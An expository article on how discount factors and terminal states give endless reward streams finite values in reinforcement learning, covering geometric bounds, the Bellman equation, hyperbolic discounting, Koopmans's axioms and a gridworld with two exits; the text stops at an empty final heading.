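# Discount factors and terminal states: how an endless stream of rewards is given a finite value

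## Why an endless sum of rewards is a problem, and how discounting bounds it

The usual way to give an agent (a program or controller that acts step by step) a goal is to have it maximise its total reward, but an agent that runs forever can collect an infinite total more or less whatever it does. Discount factors and terminal states both address this problem. In reinforcement learning, and in the theory of sequential decisions generally, a discount factor is a number between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), that sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t before it is added to the total. A terminal state ends the task, because the process never leaves that state and receives no further reward there.

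The mathematics dates from the late 1950s, when Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard worked out how to plan a long series of decisions under uncertainty. Operations research, economics, control engineering and artificial intelligence all use it. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto state the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If this is right, we need to be able to compute that sum.

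### A machine that wears out

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A machine is either good or worn, and at each step its owner either keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a good machine earns a reward of 1, and with probability one half the machine is worn by the next step. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2 and leaves it worn. Replacing the machine costs 0.5 in either state, and the next step starts with a good machine.

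This is a complete Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state, and a reward (the number the agent receives at each step). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how long the machine has been worn makes no difference.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Keep a good machine, replace a worn one" is a policy, and so is "never replace". The return is the total reward from one run, which the agent is supposed to maximise. Since the machine wears out at random, the same policy produces different returns on different runs, so we compare policies by their value, which is the expected return from a given starting state.

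A plain sum of rewards cannot rank the two policies. An owner who never replaces the machine ends up with a worn one and collects 0.2 per step forever. An owner who replaces worn machines has a good one two thirds of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5 per step. The replacing policy earns more per step on average, but both sums grow without limit, so both policies have the same value, infinity.

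MIT's course notes *Markov Decision Processes* give a simpler example, in which one policy gets a reward of 1 at every step and another gets 2. After a million steps the second is a million ahead, but both infinite sums equal ∞, so comparing them can't show that the second policy is better. A plain sum can also fail to have a value even when it stays bounded. If rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges.

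### The bound

Discounting replaces the plain sum with

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and γ is less than 1. Suppose that no reward is ever larger in size than some fixed number R_max. Then the term t steps away has size at most γ^t·R_max, and the whole return has size at most R_max times the sum of the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …

To find that sum, take the first N weights and call their total S:

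S = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(N−1)

Multiply by γ, and every term moves one place along:

γS = γ + γ² + … + γ^N

Subtract the second line from the first. Everything cancels except the two ends, which leaves (1 − γ)S = 1 − γ^N, and so

S = (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ).

As N grows, γ^N shrinks to zero because γ is below 1, and S approaches 1/(1 − γ). The return therefore lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and +R_max/(1 − γ). This bound holds on every run, so it also holds for the expected return. No smaller bound would work in general, since an agent that receives R_max at every step has a return of exactly R_max/(1 − γ).

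With γ = 0.9, the weights add up to 10. The MIT streams are worth 10 and 20, so the better stream now has the higher value. Even the alternating stream has a total, 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.53. For the machine, where no reward is larger than 1 in magnitude, every value lies between −10 and 10. If the machine starts out good, the replacing policy is worth 5.34 and the never-replace policy 3.45.

### How much lies beyond step N

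The same series shows how little the far future contributes. Leave out the first N rewards. The remaining weights are γ^N, γ^(N+1), γ^(N+2) and so on, which is the original series multiplied by γ^N. Everything after the first N steps therefore contributes at most

γ^N·R_max/(1 − γ).

Suppose γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, and an error of 0.01 in the return is acceptable. Then N must satisfy 0.99^N × 100 ≤ 0.01, or 0.99^N ≤ 0.0001. Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln(0.0001)/ln(0.99) ≈ 916.4, so 917 steps suffice. To an agent with this discount factor, the maximum reward at every step from step 917 onward is worth less than 0.01 of immediate reward.

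Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, needed this bound to prove that an agent can learn to act nearly optimally in a reasonable number of steps. Their version, which is a little simpler and a little looser, shows that (1/(1 − γ))·ln(R_max/(ε(1 − γ))) steps are enough to keep the error within ε. With the numbers above, this gives 922 steps instead of 917. The bound lets them replace an endless problem with a finite one, with a known limit on the error.

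Engineers use the bound in much the same way. Simulated robot tasks often stop at an arbitrary time limit, and a network trained to predict returns from those shortened runs learns values that leave out any rewards after the limit. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, run the simulation past the limit when they collect returns for such a network. They choose a tolerance and solve the tail bound for the number of extra steps. For γ = 0.99, rewards of size at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, their formula adds the same 917 steps.

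### Why the rewards need a ceiling

This argument relies on rewards being bounded by R_max. Without that bound, a discount factor below 1 does not guarantee a finite sum. For example, suppose γ = 0.5, which is very heavy discounting, and the rewards double at each step: 1, 2, 4, 8, … The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, so every discounted reward equals 1, and the sum is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit.

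Rewards that grow by a factor g per step give a finite total only if γ·g is below 1. A fixed ceiling on rewards is enough to make the discounted return finite, but it is not required. The rewards 1, 2, 3, 4, … have no ceiling, yet with γ = 0.5 their discounted total is 4, because the weights fall much faster than the rewards rise.

An MDP with finitely many states and actions, and a fixed reward for each state-action pair, always meets the condition, because the largest reward in the table can serve as R_max. The worn machine is an example. The condition can fail when the state can grow without limit, as with a stake that doubles every round. Kearns and Singh allow individual payoffs to be random, and instead put fixed caps on their means and variances. They call this restriction necessary for any guarantee about what an agent achieves in finite time.

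### Effective horizon and half-life

The sum of the weights, 1/(1 − γ), is also a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks, called the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and an endless stream of equal rewards has the same value as 100 of them undiscounted.

The effective horizon is only a rough measure, because rewards beyond it still count. The first N steps carry a share 1 − γ^N of the total weight. For N = 1/(1 − γ), that share is between 63% and 65% at the discount factors in the table below, so more than a third of the weight lies beyond the horizon.

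The half-life is easier to picture. It is the number of steps after which a reward counts half as much as it would now. Setting γ^h = 1/2 and solving for h gives

h = ln 2/(−ln γ).

Half of the total weight falls within the first half-life, a quarter within the second, and so on. For γ close to 1, the half-life is about 0.69 times the effective horizon.

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Half-life | Steps until the tail is below 0.01 (R_max = 1) |
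|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69.0 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692.8 | 11,508 |

Writers define "effective horizon" differently. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight, which is ln ε/ln γ rounded up. With ε = 1/2, this is the half-life rounded up to a whole step. With ε = 1% and γ = 0.99, it is 459. The effective horizon for γ = 0.99 can therefore be 69, 100, 459 or 917 steps, depending on the definition and the error tolerated. From here on, the term means 1/(1 − γ).

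### The Bellman equation

A finite value is not much use if finding it means adding up infinitely many terms for every possible run. The way around this is to notice that the return contains a copy of itself:

G = R₀ + γ(R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …)

The bracket is the return counted from the next state. Take expectations on both sides, and the value V(s) of a state s under a fixed policy satisfies

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s, a, s′)·V(s′)

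where a is the action that the policy gives for s, r(s, a) is its reward, P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the Bellman equation. There is one such equation per state. For the replacing policy, with g the value of a good machine and w the value of a worn one, they are

g = 1 + 0.9(0.5g + 0.5w)
w = −0.5 + 0.9g

and ordinary school algebra gives g = 5.34 and w = 4.31. An infinite sum over random futures has turned into two equations with two unknowns.

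To find the best policy, as opposed to evaluating one already chosen, put a maximum over actions on the right-hand side:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s, a, s′)·V(s′) ]

For the worn machine, replacing gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31, while keeping it one more step gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08, so replacing is slightly better.

Without discounting, this equation may have no solution or more than one. For example, if a single state leads back to itself with reward 1, the equation at γ = 1 is V = 1 + V, which has no solution. If the reward is 0 instead, the equation becomes V = V, which every number satisfies. When γ is below 1, the equation always has exactly one solution.

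The right-hand side defines an update, B, that takes any list of guesses V, one number per state, and returns a new list BV. If the largest gap between two lists V and W at any state is d, then the largest gap between BV and BW is at most γd.

For any given state and action, the reward is the same for both lists, so subtracting one bracket from the other cancels it and leaves γ times a weighted average of the gaps V(s′) − W(s′). Each gap is at most d in size, so their average is too, and the two brackets differ by at most γd.

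Suppose action a is best under V. Under W, a scores at most γd less, and the best action under W scores at least as well as a. So the maximum under V exceeds the maximum under W by at most γd. The same argument with V and W swapped gives the reverse bound. Both bounds hold at every state, which proves the claim.

The name for an update like this is a contraction, and the rest follows from a theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922, which Rawat proves in full:

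- There is at most one solution. If V and W both solve the equation, the update leaves both unchanged, so their gap d satisfies d ≤ γd, and with γ below 1 that forces d = 0.
- A solution exists. Start from any list and keep updating. Each change is at most γ times the one before, so by the geometric series again all the changes from update k onwards add up to at most γ^k/(1 − γ) times the first change. That shrinks to zero, so the lists settle on a limit, and the update leaves the limit unchanged.
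- Repetition finds it. The distance to the solution shrinks by a factor of γ or better with every update, so after k updates it is at most γ^k times what it was at the start.

The solution V is the best achievable return. Updating V with a fixed policy's action in each state never gives more than updating it with the best action, which gives back V. Repeating the fixed policy's update leads to that policy's own value, which therefore cannot exceed V. If a policy takes a maximising action in every state, its update leaves V unchanged, so its value is exactly V.

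The contraction argument does not require a finite number of states. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the same proof for robots whose positions and motor commands vary continuously, using integrals instead of sums. The proof assumes bounded rewards, γ below 1, at least one permitted action in every state, and a well-defined update. Lee adds that the guarantee covers only the exact update. Convergence may behave differently if a neural network approximates the values.

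### What a discount factor near 1 costs

Value iteration repeats the update until the values settle. For the machine, starting from zero for both states, the first four rounds give (1, 0.2), (1.54, 0.4), (1.87, 0.89) and (2.24, 1.19). The true values are (5.34, 4.31), so the method converges slowly here, and the larger error is still 3.12 after four rounds.

The updates converge slowly because, starting from zero, k updates compute the best return obtainable in exactly k steps. The error comes from the rewards after step k, which the tail bound limits. At γ = 0.99, the bound limits the error to at most 0.01 after 917 updates, and Rawat's machine takes 847. At γ = 0.9 the machine takes 59, and at γ = 0.5 only 6.

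Rawat found the same pattern in larger problems by generating random fifty-state processes, each with a fixed policy, and counting the updates needed to bring the error below 0.001. It took 81 updates at γ = 0.9, 1,075 at γ = 0.99 and 13,097 at γ = 0.999. Each tenfold increase in the effective horizon multiplied the number of updates by 12 or 13. The count grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ), but slightly faster because the values also get larger, which increases the initial error.

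A discount factor near 1 also makes it harder to know when to stop updating, because the values can change very little with each update and still be far from correct. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives a safe rule for stopping. The error is below ε once an update changes no value by as much as ε(1 − γ)/γ. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that means waiting until every change is below about 0.0001.

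Mistakes in the rewards grow by the same factor. If a designer overstates every reward by 0.1, every value is too high by 1 at γ = 0.9, and by 100 at γ = 0.999.

The slow convergence seems to be partly real and partly the result of a pessimistic bound. Howard showed in 1960 that on some problems the error shrinks by a factor of exactly γ per update. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also cites lower bounds, proved by other researchers, for a whole family of methods built on the Bellman update, so a better analysis cannot remove the problem altogether.

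But much of the remaining error is often harmless. After four updates both of the machine's values are more than 3 too low, but the difference between them is 1.06, close to the true 1.03. Choosing an action depends only on such differences, and the updates give the correct policy from the second round on. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, prove a general result of this kind. They measure error by how much it varies between states, ignoring any amount by which all the values are off together. If there is a single best policy, and under it the process settles into the same recurring group of states wherever it starts, this error shrinks strictly faster than γ per update and keeps shrinking geometrically even as γ approaches 1. *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for problems in which the best policy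 leads from every state to every other. The number of updates still grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but only logarithmically.

A small γ avoids these problems, but the agent may then miss the long-term effects of its actions. In *Making Complex Decisions*, Russell and Norvig list discounting as one of three ways to get totals that can be compared. Discounting makes the return of an endless sequence finite if the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. If the environment has terminal states and the agent follows a proper policy, which is guaranteed to reach one eventually, a plain sum with γ = 1 also works. If the task never ends, the agent can instead compare policies by their average reward per step.

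## Choosing between a sooner and a later reward: why the weights are geometric

Weights other than geometric ones can also keep an endless total finite. The weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … add up to about 1.64, so they give a finite return when rewards are bounded. The usual argument for the geometric weights γ^t is that an agent using them carries out the plans it made earlier, while an agent using other weights may keep changing its plans.

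Suppose an agent can have a reward of 100 at time t or a reward of 110 at time t + 1. At time 0, geometric weights make these worth 100γ^t and 110γ^(t+1). Dividing both by γ^t leaves 100 and 110γ, so the comparison doesn't depend on t. With γ = 0.95 the later reward is worth more (104.5 against 100), and with γ = 0.9 the sooner one is (100 against 99). Either way, the agent makes the same choice at time 0 as at time t.

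Economists often use hyperbolic discounting to describe how people choose. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weights fall. With k = 1, 30 steps before the 100 is available, it is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and the 110 is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44, so the agent plans to wait. When the 100 becomes available, it is worth 100 and the 110, still one step away, is worth 55, so the agent takes the 100. Its preference switches nine steps before the 100 is available, when both rewards are worth 10.

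The reversal happens because an extra step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a smaller proportion when the delay is already long. Going from no delay to one step halves the weight, but going from 30 steps to 31 reduces it by only about 3%. If k is below 0.1, the agent waits for the 110 at any distance, so no reversal occurs.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) cite experiments in which many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

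### What a change of plan can cost

Lattimore and Hutter also construct a case in which an agent with inconsistent weights earns nothing. At each step the agent can stop or wait. Stopping gives a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, and waiting gives none. The agent gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and ignores everything after that. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever.

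For an agent with γ = 0.9, stopping at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, respectively. The agent plans to stop at step 3 because that has the highest value, and it follows this plan when it reaches step 3.

Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead use the same kind of moving window. Lattimore and Hutter think it rarely causes serious problems in games, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

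Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the classic account of such plans. People who foresee their own change of mind can bind themselves in advance, or discard the plans they know they won't follow and pick the best of the rest. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* gives an older example from the economist Alfred Marshall, who noticed that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts instead of keeping a cheaper stock at home. Strotz was the first to trace the need for such devices to non-geometric discounting.

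An agent that chooses only among plans it will follow can end up accepting less. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take something it values at 8, or move on to a second choice between outcomes it now values at 9 and 5. By the time it makes the second choice, its weights will have changed, and it will pick the outcome it now values at 5. An agent that foresees this takes the 8. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a plan the agent will follow exists under mild conditions, but there may be several. The stopping problem has two, one that stops at odd steps and one that stops at even steps, and they yield different rewards.

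### Stationary preferences

The case for geometric weights can also start from preferences. Preferences are stationary if two futures that share a first step keep their ranking when that step is dropped. For example, tea today followed by x is better than tea today followed by y exactly when x starting today is better than y starting today.

Suppose the agent ranks futures by a weighted sum of rewards, with weight 1 on the present step and weight γ on the next. It is then indifferent between a reward of γ now and a reward of 1 one step later. If we add an empty step before both options, the agent is still indifferent, by stationarity. So γ times the weight at step 1 equals the weight at step 2, which is therefore γ². Each further empty step multiplies the weight by another γ, so the weight at step k is γᵏ.

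This argument compares futures on a single day. If the agent applies the same weights every day, counting from the present, it will also rank the same continuations tomorrow as it does today, so the passage of time alone won't change its plans.

Stationary preferences alone do not imply a weighted sum of rewards; the derivation started by assuming one. Some artificial intelligence textbooks nevertheless conclude that stationarity allows only plain sums (γ = 1) and discounted sums.

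### What Koopmans proved

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, did not start from a sum. He considered endless streams of consumption and made five assumptions about the utility of a whole stream. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, part of an online guide to the history of economics, explains them:

- Continuity: small changes to a stream don't cause jumps in its utility.
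- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can matter.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of first periods doesn't depend on what follows, and the ranking of continuations doesn't depend on the first period.
- Stationarity, as above.
- Boundedness: there is a best stream and a worst one.

Koopmans used these assumptions to prove impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, at least for broad classes of streams. The assumptions lead to a recursive rule, in which the utility of a stream depends on its first period and on the utility of the rest, but they do not imply a geometric sum. The economist Boyd notes that such a rule lets impatience vary with income.

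For example, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let a stream that starts with reward x have utility x + (0.9 − 0.4x) × (utility of the rest). This rule satisfies all five assumptions, but the discount depends on the reward. If nothing follows, the rewards 0, 1 are worth 0.9, which is more than the 0.85 that 0.5, 0.5 are worth. If a reward of 1 follows at every later step, the preference reverses, with 0, 1 worth 1.80 and 0.5, 0.5 worth 1.83. A discounted sum cannot produce this reversal, because the same continuation adds the same amount to both streams.

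Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state exactly which other conditions are required for the sum. The main one, which Koopmans also used, is that trade-offs between the first two periods must not depend on what comes later. The rest are technical, including one that makes the future matter little once it is far enough away.

Without the condition on the remote future, a "discount" factor above 1 is not ruled out. Bleichrodt and colleagues give a formula that values a constant stream at u/(1 − ρ), where u is the utility per period and ρ is the factor, even when ρ is above 1. Suppose ρ is 2, a day of cake is worth 1 and a day of bread is worth 0. Then cake for any finite number of days followed by bread is better than bread forever, but cake forever is worse, because the formula values it at −1 and bread forever at 0.

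Koopmans's assumptions, applied to every possible stream, imply that utility is bounded, a consequence he did not foresee. If utility had no upper limit, some streams would have infinite totals, like the doubling rewards in the previous section. Bleichrodt and colleagues remove the need for a bound by ranking only streams whose discounted totals are finite.

None of this shows that anyone's preferences are stationary. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical condition empirically, and observed violations of it led economists to hyperbolic models.

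### Finite totals and consistent plans

A set of weights can give a finite total without giving a consistent plan, and vice versa. The table assumes that the agent measures delay from the time of each decision.

| Weight on a reward t steps away | Total finite for all bounded rewards? | Plans consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| γ^t, with γ below 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 (no discounting) | no | yes, where totals exist |
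| 1/(1 + t) | no | no |
| 1/(1 + t)² | yes | no |
| 1 for this step and the next, then 0 | yes | no |

The sum of the plain hyperbolic weights, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, reaches only about 14.4 after a million terms, but it grows without limit. Squaring the weights makes the sum finite, but the preference still reverses. From 30 steps away, the later reward of 110 is worth more than the sooner reward of 100 (0.107 against 0.104). At the moment of choice, the sooner reward is worth more (100 against 27.5).

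### Weights fixed to the calendar

An agent can also weight rewards by date. A reward at step 40 then has the same weight whether the agent considers it at step 1 or step 39. The relative weight of any two dates never changes, so the agent has no reason to revise its plan.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is consistent over time essentially only if the weights it uses at a later time are a constant multiple of the ones it started with. Geometric weights meet this condition even when the agent restarts them at each decision, because γ^(t−k) is γ^t multiplied by a constant. They are the only restarting weights that do, a result that goes back to Strotz.

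In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) assumes only that the calendar weights w₁, w₂, … are positive, never increase and have a finite sum. He measures how far ahead the agent looks by counting the steps, starting from the current one, needed to cover half of the remaining weight. For geometric weights this number is the half-life, which is the same at every time step.

Another choice of weights is w_k = 1/(k(k + 1)), which equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). The weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, because all the other terms cancel. Half of that total lies in the next k steps, so the agent looks 10 steps ahead at step 10 and 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. The agent becomes more far-sighted over time without changing its plan.

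Hutter likes a growing horizon because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance. Any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Five moves, for example, are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which uses general discount functions in a working agent, also favours combining consistency with a growing horizon.

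The drawback of these weights is that the agent treats identical choices differently at different time steps. It takes a reward of 100 at step k over 110 at step k + 1 if k is below 20, but waits for the 110 if k is above 20. Its policy therefore has to depend on the time step as well as the state.

### A discount that depends on the state and action

Koopmans's streams are certain, but an agent usually chooses among uncertain futures. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives discounting for that setting from seven axioms about preferences over "prospects", each of which is a starting state and a policy to follow from there.

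Four of the axioms are the standard ones behind expected utility. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank two continuation plans the same way before and after taking an action. The seventh, horizon continuity, requires that the utility of following a policy for n steps and then switching to any other policy approaches the utility of following the first one forever as n grows.

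Fix a state and an action. The agent has one utility scale for continuations before it acts and another afterwards, and dynamic consistency makes the two scales agree on every ranking, including rankings of gambles. Two such scales can differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, by an added constant and a positive multiplier. So

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

where Π is the policy followed after action a, s′ is the next state and E is the expected value. The constant R is the reward and the multiplier Γ is the discount. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same everywhere, or even below 1, as long as discounting wins in the long run. If an agent alternates between two states with factors 1.2 and 0.5, each round trip multiplies later rewards by 0.6, and a reward of 1 per step adds up to 5.5.

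Earlier derivations by Meyer and Epstein produced a similar equation but capped the factor at 1. They reasoned that if one state and action repeated forever, a factor above 1 would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that such repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player can't play the same opening pawn move repeatedly. This seems right, and where an action can lead back to the state it was taken in, horizon continuity already rules out a factor of 1 or more.

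Using a fixed γ can reverse the order of a designer's preferences. Pitis describes a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths, who can jump down but not climb back up. The designer values staying forever on the high path at 50, on the middle path at 0 and on the low path at 100, and also assigns values to routes that jump down. With γ = 0.9, rewards that match the designer's values for the best routes make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, so the middle path now ranks above the high one. No other fixed γ below 1 solves this problem.

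But Pitis also proves that, for any γ below 1, some reward function gives the correct optimal policy and the correct optimal values. A fixed discount factor can therefore get the optimal policy and its values right and still misrank suboptimal policies. This matters because an agent that is still learning has to compare suboptimal policies with each other.

### Recovering guarantees for endless tasks

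The proof that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution requires each update to shrink errors by a fixed factor below 1, and general weights may not provide one. With hyperbolic weights and k = 1, the ratio of each weight to the previous one starts at 1/2, reaches 10/11 by the tenth step, and approaches 1, so no fixed factor below 1 bounds every ratio.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, cap this one-step ratio. With a cap of 0.99, the weights are hyperbolic up to step 99 and geometric after that, and they add up to about 6.18 instead of infinity. The geometric part is an ordinary discounted problem with a unique solution. The agent can work backwards from its values through the finite number of earlier steps.

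The cap does change some preferences. Without it, the agent would pass up a reward of 100 to get 100.5 one step later if both were about 200 steps away, but with the cap it would never wait for the 100.5.

Another of their methods uses the fact that 1/(1 + t) is the average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1. The agent learns values for a few discount factors and combines them using time-dependent weights. In the long run the largest factor dominates, and since it is below 1, the problem remains well defined.

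Moghimi and colleagues tested this method on 50 Atari games against a version that restarts its hyperbolic weights at every step. The consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. It also did considerably better than an inconsistent agent that was given the time, so knowing the time does not fully explain the gain. Each game had only three runs, so the results for individual games are uncertain, but the overall pattern suggests that inconsistency hurts performance in practice.

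Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that their learning agent eventually acts almost optimally in a very broad class of environments. They extend the result from geometric discounting to calendar weights for which the ratio of each weight to the previous one eventually stays below a fixed number less than 1. This condition keeps the agent's horizon bounded, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that looks further ahead as it ages. The condition excludes Hutter's weights 1/(k(k + 1)), for example, because their ratio k/(k + 2) approaches 1.

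## A grid with two exits: when an agent wants to leave and when it wants to stay

Discounting changes how much later rewards count. In many tasks the agent also affects how many rewards it receives, because some of its actions end the task. Whether it does better by ending the task or prolonging it depends largely on the reward for an ordinary step.

Russell and Norvig's *Making Complex Decisions* uses a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, (1,1), where the first number is the column and the second is the row. A wall fills (2,2). The top right corner, (4,3), is an exit worth +1, and the square below it, (4,2), is an exit worth −1. Entering either exit ends the task. Every other square gives the same reward r for each step the agent spends there, and the agent adds up its rewards without discounting.

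The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves as intended 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. The plan "up, up, right, right, right" goes as intended only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time, so the agent needs a policy that covers every square it might slip into.

Russell and Norvig's standard version gives a reward of r = −0.04 per step. Reaching the +1 exit after ten steps then gives a total of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the best policy has an expected total of 0.705 from the start. At (3,1), the short route to the +1 exit passes the −1 exit, so the best policy goes left and takes the longer route around the wall.

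### Four ranges of step reward

Russell and Norvig give the best policy for four ranges of r:

| Step reward r | Best policy |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and risks slipping into the −1 exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Goes to the +1 exit and takes no risk at all of entering the −1 exit |
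| above 0 | Avoids both exits forever |

Six other policies are best for other values of r. The standard −0.04 falls in the gap between the second and third rows.

An agent at (3,2), next to the −1 exit, may choose that exit if the penalty for each step is large enough. If it never slipped, it could go right and get −1, or go up and then right and get +1. The second route takes one more step but its final reward is 2 higher, so it is better unless the penalty per step is more than 2. With slips, the longer route takes more than one extra step on average and can still end in the −1 exit, so a smaller penalty is enough to make the agent go straight for the −1 exit.

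In the third range, the agent deliberately walks into walls. At (4,1), directly below the −1 exit, moving left carries a 10% chance of slipping up into the exit. The agent avoids this risk by pushing down against the edge of the grid. It stays where it is until it slips left, which takes ten steps on average.

If c is the penalty for each step and V is the value of (3,1), the square to the left, then pushing down is worth V − 10c and moving left is worth (0.8V − 0.1 − c)/0.9. The two are equal when c = (1 + V)/80. From (3,1), an agent that takes no risks needs 10.3 steps on average to reach the +1 exit, so V = 1 − 10.3c. Solving for c gives 2/90.3 ≈ 0.0221, which is the published threshold.

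### Staying forever

If r is positive, every extra step adds to the total, and entering an exit gives up all the steps that could have followed. Only (3,3), (3,2) and (4,1) border an exit. On each of these squares, the agent moves directly away from the exit so that a slip can't carry it in. On the other squares, the agent's choice of action makes no difference.

This policy is improper because it never reaches a terminal state. Even with r = 0.01, the total passes 1 after 100 steps and grows without limit. The plain sum is finite for the best policies in the first three ranges but not for this one, and we can't use it to rank different ways of staying. Russell and Norvig consider improper policies a good reason to discount.

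Discounting makes the value of staying forever finite, at r/(1 − γ), but staying can still be worth more than leaving. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.02, staying forever is worth 2, while the better exit is worth 1.

The exact threshold is easiest to find without slips. Suppose the agent is at (3,3), next to the +1 exit. If it leaves, it gets r now and 1 at the next step, for a value of r + γ. If it stays forever, it gets r now and the same endless stream again from the next step, for a value of r + γ·r/(1 − γ). Staying is better exactly when r/(1 − γ) is greater than 1, or

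r > 1 − γ.

Waiting for a while and then leaving is never better than both leaving at once and staying forever. Delaying the exit by n steps changes the agent's return from 1 to (1 − γⁿ)·r/(1 − γ) + γⁿ·1. This is a weighted average of the value of staying forever, r/(1 − γ), and the value of leaving at once, 1, so it lies between them.

The threshold is 0.1 for γ = 0.9, 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999, so a more far-sighted agent needs a smaller step reward to keep it from leaving. As γ approaches 1, the threshold approaches 0, which matches the undiscounted grid. With a step reward of 0.05, an agent with γ = 0.9 leaves because staying is worth only 0.5, while an agent with γ = 0.99 stays because the same stream is worth 5. Slips delay the agent but don't change the threshold, because it can still reach the +1 exit without risking the −1 exit.

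An exit worth E has the same value as an endless reward of (1 − γ)·E per step. If the −1 exit were the only one and the agent never slipped, an agent with γ = 0.99 would take it whenever the per-step reward r was below −0.01.

### Adding a constant to every reward

The four ranges differ only in a constant c added to the reward for each step, whichever action the agent takes. This constant can change which policy is best only if the task can end. In a task that never ends, it adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the policies keep the same order.

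If the task ends after T steps, the agent collects the constant only T times. The extra amount is then c·(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), from the formula for the sum of the first T weights. T is usually random, so the expected shift is

c·(1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ).

The shift depends on the policy, because some policies end the task sooner than others. As γ approaches 1, the shift approaches c times the expected length of the task.

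With γ = 0.99, adding c = 1 to every reward raises the return by 9.6 for a policy that finishes in 10 steps, by 63.4 for one that finishes in 100 steps, and by 100 for one that never finishes. Adding a positive constant therefore favors policies that take longer to finish, and adding a negative one favors those that finish sooner. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the ranking of policies.

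In the grid with γ = 0.99, adding 0.06 to the reward for each step changes r from −0.04 to 0.02, and the agent stops leaving. The agent would behave as before if it kept receiving the extra 0.06 per step forever after exiting. This would add 0.06/(1 − 0.99) = 6 to the value of each exit, raising the two values from 1 and −1 to 7 and 5. The usual convention of giving terminal states zero reward is therefore neutral only if zero is the right baseline for the other rewards.

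A designer can also add a constant to the reward by accident. Some learning methods penalise an agent for departing from uniformly random behaviour, and with n actions the penalty includes a fixed term proportional to log n. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when this term accumulates only while the agent survives, it becomes a penalty for staying alive.

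### A hidden bonus in imitation learning

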